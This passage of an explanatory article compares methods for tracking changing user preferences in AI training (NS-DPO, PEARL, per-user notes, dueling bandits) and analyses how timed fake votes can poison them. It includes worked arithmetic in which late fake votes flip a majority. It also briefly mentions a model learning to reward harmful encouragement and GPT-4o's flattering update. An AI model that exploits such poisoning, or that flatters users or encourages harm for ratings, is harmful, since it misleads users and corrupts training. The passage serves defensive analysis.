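| Survey questions on world affairs | American preferences gradually give way to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Above 60% for NS-DPO, about 55% for DPO |
| UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts | Labels switch from one reward model to another at period 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO above 50% throughout; DPO falls behind when the two reward models disagree on most pairs |
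| Requests that test a model's safety | Labels gradually shift from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead |

After sudden changes, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points when the switch came late and affected most pairs. It made little difference when the two sets of preferences disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. It also matched DPO on UltraFeedback when the preferences did not change, but the labels came from a reward model. Discounting should do more harm with human votes, which are noisier and so need more averaging.

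Adding each vote's date to the prompt so the model could work out the trend did not help noticeably. In a smaller experiment with artificial features, training only on a recent window of votes worked about as well as NS-DPO if the window matched the time since preferences had settled. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting, γ, and stayed above 80% accuracy for any value from 0.5 to 0.97.

On the safety data, the researchers set γ using the date of the change, which a company would not know. If the change came at period 81, their formula would give a γ of about 0.76, and a vote from just before the change would have less than 1% of the weight of a new one. On the other two data sets they used 0.95.

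The survey experiment also simulates a change in the pool of voters at least as well as it simulates preference drift. The votes shift because German, Japanese or Brazilian opinions replace American ones, not because any American changes their mind. A method that weights votes only by date will follow either kind of change. If a chatbot launches in a new country, NS-DPO will move towards the new users' preferences and away from those of the original users.

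### The price of recency

Suppose a company has 100 honest votes from each of 100 periods, and an attacker adds 100 fake votes in the last one. The fake votes make up 1.0% of the data. With γ at 0.95, the honest votes have a total weight of

100 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.95) = 1,988

and the fake ones a weight of 100, which is 4.8% of the total. The table compares this with how much weight the method would give to honest votes cast since a real change ten periods ago.

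| γ | Weight of honest votes since a real change | Weight of 100 fake votes in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 9.1% |

Any γ that lets the model follow real users' changing preferences sooner also gives more weight to a late attack. Suppose all the votes compare the same two answers, and 52% of honest voters prefer A. If an attacker then adds 100 votes for B, A keeps 51.5% of the vote when all votes count equally. With a γ of 0.95, A's share falls to 49.5% and B wins.

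The attacker's advantage comes from timing, because if they cast one fake vote in every period instead, the fakes have 1.0% of the weight whatever γ is. Discounting also helps a model recover once an attack stops, because at γ = 0.95 a vote loses half its weight in about 14 periods. Under equal weighting, the fake votes would count fully for as long as the company kept them.

A vote's weight is only a rough guide to its influence. Like DPO, NS-DPO makes its largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the vote, and these will often include fake votes that contradict what the model has learned. In the poisoning experiments, a hundred bad examples had a measurable effect even when they made up only about 1% of the data.

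### Forgetting only what has gone wrong

A user who switches from preferring long answers to preferring short ones may still care just as much about a formal tone. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, a preprint dated November, argue that a system should relearn such a user's preference for length and keep what it has learned about tone.

PEARL does not retrain a language model. It is a small program that chooses among answers from several models, after predicting how a particular user would rate each one on a scale from 0 to 1. The user rates only the answer they see. This makes PEARL a bandit algorithm, meaning a program that repeatedly picks an option and learns only how well that option did. If it always picked the answer with the highest prediction, it might never discover that the user had come to prefer something else. It therefore adds a bonus for answers it is unsure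 about:

prediction + 4 × E × u

Here u is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and E is a running average of how far its recent predictions for this user have missed. After each rating, this error tracker becomes

new E = 0.3 × old E + 0.7 × |rating − prediction|

The uncertainty depends on what the program has already tried. If g is a list of an answer's features, then u = √(gᵀMg), where M is a matrix that records the remaining uncertainty in every direction. In ordinary bandit methods of this type, M can only shrink as ratings accumulate. PEARL adds a step that makes it grow again. If the latest error is larger than E, and E is above 0.05, then

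M becomes M + 0.01 × (rating − prediction)² × ggᵀ

The term ggᵀ increases the uncertainty only for the features of the answer that caused the surprise. A cap keeps the uncertainty from rising above its starting level.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy illustrate the idea with verbosity and formality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that u is 0.10 for both attributes and E is 0.10. The program shows a long answer of average formality and predicts a rating of 0.9. The actual rating is 0.2, so the error is 0.7.

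| | Before the rating | After the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Error tracker E | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty about verbosity | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| Uncertainty about formality | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Bonus for exploring verbosity | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Bonus for exploring formality | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Most of the immediate response comes from the tracker, which makes PEARL explore more in every direction for this user. The selective part is small after one surprise and grows if the surprises continue. PEARL's predictions change only when it retrains its network, about every 1,000 interactions, so at first it changes only how much it explores.

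### PEARL on real ratings and inverted ones

The main test used PRISM, the data set in which participants rated answers from 21 models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept 5,011 interactions in which a person had rated four answers clearly differently. They trained the program on half of each user's data, then inverted some users' later ratings, so that the answer a user had liked best became their least favorite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers after ten passes through the data.

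| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without restored uncertainty | Highest prediction only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | (not reported) | 0.684 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.537 |

When half the users changed, PEARL scored 4.0 points (on a scale of 100) above greedy selection, which always takes the highest prediction. It scored 2.5 points above the best competing neural bandit, which is PEARL without the step that restores uncertainty. When nobody changed, PEARL scored 0.3 points below greedy selection, a difference that could be due to chance. A program that stopped learning before the change did worse than choosing at random once 75% of users had inverted ratings.

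Forgetting everything evenly did badly here. With half the users inverted, the best sliding-window method scored 0.560, and a method that increased all uncertainty by about 1% at each step scored 0.581. Restoring uncertainty after every rating, surprising or not, scored 0.637, almost as much as PEARL. So the gain seems to depend more on where the program restores uncertainty than on the surprise that triggers it.

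The ten passes make PEARL look better than it would with real users, who had only about 3.3 interactions each and wouldn't rate the same answers ten times. After a single pass, greedy selection was 1.3 points ahead when a quarter of users had their preferences inverted, and the two methods were statistically tied when half did. PEARL led only when three quarters did, by 4.7 points. When the inversion happened gradually over three passes, PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy selection but only 0.2 ahead of the version without restored uncertainty.

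The experiments also don't test users whose preference for verbosity changes while their preference for formality stays the same. An inverted user reverses every rating, and the change is partial only because other users keep their old ratings. A direct test would reverse only a person's preference for verbosity and measure whether PEARL still chose the right level of formality.

### Would PEARL follow a slip or a lie?

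In the verbosity example, a slip of the slider would have produced the same numbers as a change of taste. PEARL recovers quickly from a single slip. If its next three predictions miss by only 0.10 each, the tracker falls from 0.52 to 0.23, 0.14 and 0.11. The uncertainty it restores depends on the square of the error, so small errors have little effect. But the trigger compares each error with the user's own average, and the errors for an erratic user whose taste never changes will often exceed that average. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report that the trigger fires in about 40% of interactions.

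No method can respond this fast and also reliably tell a real change from a slip. Suppose that a user's preference has a 1% chance of having just reversed, and that 10% of votes are slips. A vote against the old preference is nine times as likely after a reversal as without one. One such vote raises the probability of a reversal to only 8%, so a slip is still much more likely. Two in a row raise it to 45%, and three to 88%. Exploring is reasonable after one vote, since it does little harm and produces more votes to judge by.

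The preprint's appendices contain little evidence on noise. The only added noise is random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, on the 0-to-1 scale, in a simulation with ten users. PRISM's ratings already include some human inconsistency, but no experiment increases it to see when PEARL begins to follow mistaken ratings.

The PEARL paper includes no explicit test of dishonest votes either. Inverting a user's ratings simulates a change in preferences, but it could equally simulate a troll who marks down whatever they think is good, much like the trolls in Meta's experiments who reversed 80% of their labels. PEARL would adapt to the troll in the same way, and the 4.0 points would measure how much better it had learned to produce what the troll falsely rated as good. Repeated votes help rule out slips but not dishonesty, because a dishonest voter can be consistent.

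### Keeping each user's changes separate

A false vote does less harm if it affects only the person who cast it. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, an assistant keeps separate written notes about each user. If the notes don't make clear what the user wants, the assistant asks a question before acting. After it acts, it accepts a correction, and a separate prompt checks whether the correction shows something lasting about the user. If so, the assistant rewrites the closest existing note or adds a new one.

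The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users who gave household tasks to a robot and 20 who shopped online. After the assistants had learned the users' preferences, the researchers changed those preferences, let the assistants learn again, and measured success on new tasks without further feedback.

| Assistant | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Learns only from questions asked beforehand | 35.7% | 56.0% |
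| Learns only from corrections | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Learns from both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse than one with no notes. Its notes still gave clear answers, so it had no reason to ask whether they were out of date. Letting users correct the assistant solved this problem. The paper proves that one corrected mistake is enough for an assistant to catch up with each change, provided that its notes otherwise settle the choice and the correction identifies the right action. The proof also assumes that users are truthful. The researchers acknowledge that the system does not explicitly handle mistaken feedback, so one careless correction can overwrite a note that was right, whereas in a shared model thousands of other votes would outweigh it.

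Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, adapt more gradually. Their system summarises product reviews and keeps a weight for each topic a user might care about. If w is the weight of a topic, z the topic's share of the summary, and f the user's rating minus their usual rating, the new weight is proportional to

w × exp(s × f × z)

where s is the size of the step. Suppose price and durability each have a weight of 0.5, 80% of a summary is about price, and the user rates it 0.3 above their usual level. With s at 1, the weight on price rises to 0.54. A single false rating therefore moves the estimate slightly instead of replacing it. The system also keeps every weight above a small minimum, so it can recover interest in a topic that the user had ignored.

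In a simulation, Roy and colleagues switched a user's interest from one topic to another. Two versions of the system adapted to the change after a delay. The one that chose review sentences partly at random shifted its weights to the new topic, while the one that always chose the highest-scoring sentences recovered only weakly, probably because it kept showing the old topic and got little feedback on the new one. The researchers also ran a study in which 61 people chose the personalised summary over a generic one in 69.9% of comparisons, but it did not test changing preferences.

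Keeping separate notes or weights for each user protects other users from an attacker's votes only as long as the company doesn't train a shared model on those votes. PEARL separates users less, because each has their own error tracker but all share one network and one uncertainty matrix. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that a surprise from one user barely affects the estimates for people with different tastes. They did not test this with hostile users, and a user whose features resemble the attacker's would have less protection.

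Adapting to each person also makes biased feedback harder to notice. In the therapy chatbot simulations, a model had to identify which 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. A system with personal notes could simply record that a user likes encouragement.

### Two readings of the same votes

Theorists study the conflict between following change and resisting false votes in dueling bandits, programs that pick two options at a time and learn only which one wins. They judge a program by its regret, the total it loses by not making the best choices.

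One group of studies treats changes in the votes as real changes in preference. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) allows preferences to follow any sequence. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) measures the program against a target that moves with preferences, so a program that keeps choosing the old favourite after a change does badly.

Work on corruption assumes that the true preferences stay fixed and an adversary falsifies some of the results. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) limits the total falsification to C and bounds the regret. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) separates the regret caused by the program's decisions from the error added by corrupted feedback. Because regret is measured against the fixed preferences, a program does badly if it abandons the old favourite.

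One program can't satisfy both measures using votes alone. Suppose that A wins for a long time and B then wins for C rounds. Users may have switched to B, or they may still prefer A and an attacker has falsified the last C results. The votes are the same in both cases, so the program makes the same choices. If it loses one point for each wrong choice and picks B in k of those C rounds, it loses C − k points in the first case and k in the second. Whatever k is, it loses at least C/2 points in one of the two cases.

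This agrees with a result cited in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), that the unavoidable loss for a related kind of bandit grows in proportion to C. A company can reduce C by limiting how many training votes each account may cast on a subject, though it can't do much about the proportion itself.

### Which mistake costs more

When a company can't tell whether a change is real, it can still compare the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the change is real, M the cost of ignoring a real change, and F the cost of learning a false one. Learning from the new votes has the lower expected cost when

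p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means when p > F / (M + F)

If a user seems to have stopped liking emojis, wrongly dropping them is about as bad as wrongly keeping them, so a probability just above 50% that the preference has changed is enough to act on. If a programmer seems to want a coding assistant to delete files without asking, wrongly learning this might do nine times as much harm as failing to learn it, and the threshold is 90%. With the earlier figures for slips, three contrary votes in a row give a probability of 88%, which is enough to drop the emojis but not to start deleting files. A single discount rate for all subjects, as in NS-DPO, doesn't allow for this difference.

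A company can keep recent votes out of training for a while, but the delay alone doesn't reduce their weight. If the company holds back the latest five periods and then trains on them with a γ of 0.95, the 100 fake votes still have 4.8% of the weight when they are the newest in the training set. The delay helps only if the company uses it to look for linked accounts, show stored answers to a random sample of users, or ask some of the same people again. Limiting the total weight of each period would help without any investigation. If the last period's 200 votes together counted for no more than 100, the fake votes' share would fall to 2.5%, although that period's honest votes would also count for half as much.

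**Staged updates.** The company can also release a newly trained model to a few users first. If it goes to 1% of users for a week and 10% for the next, and the company finds a fault at the end of the second week, users will have had 5.5% of the exposure they would have had if everyone had received the model at once. The same schedule delays a good update by two weeks for most users. A small release can also miss a narrow fault. If one user in a thousand asks about the poisoned subject, a first stage of 1,000 people will include about one of them, so the company still needs to test the model directly on subjects where votes have changed. It must also judge the early stages by something other than the votes it trained on, since GPT-4o's flattering update did well in an A/B test that included thumbs ratings.

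If an update turns out badly, the company can restore an earlier model, but the votes that caused the problem will still be in its records. They will also be among the newest, so NS-DPO will give them high weights again in the next training run. The company therefore has to exclude or correct those votes before it retrains, and it needs a record of which votes went into each version to know which ones to examine. A slow attack may have influenced several earlier versions too, so the most recent version to pass the company's tests may not be safe to restore. Personal notes need a history as well. The assistant in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* overwrites a note when it learns something new, so undoing a false correction would require a saved copy of the earlier text.
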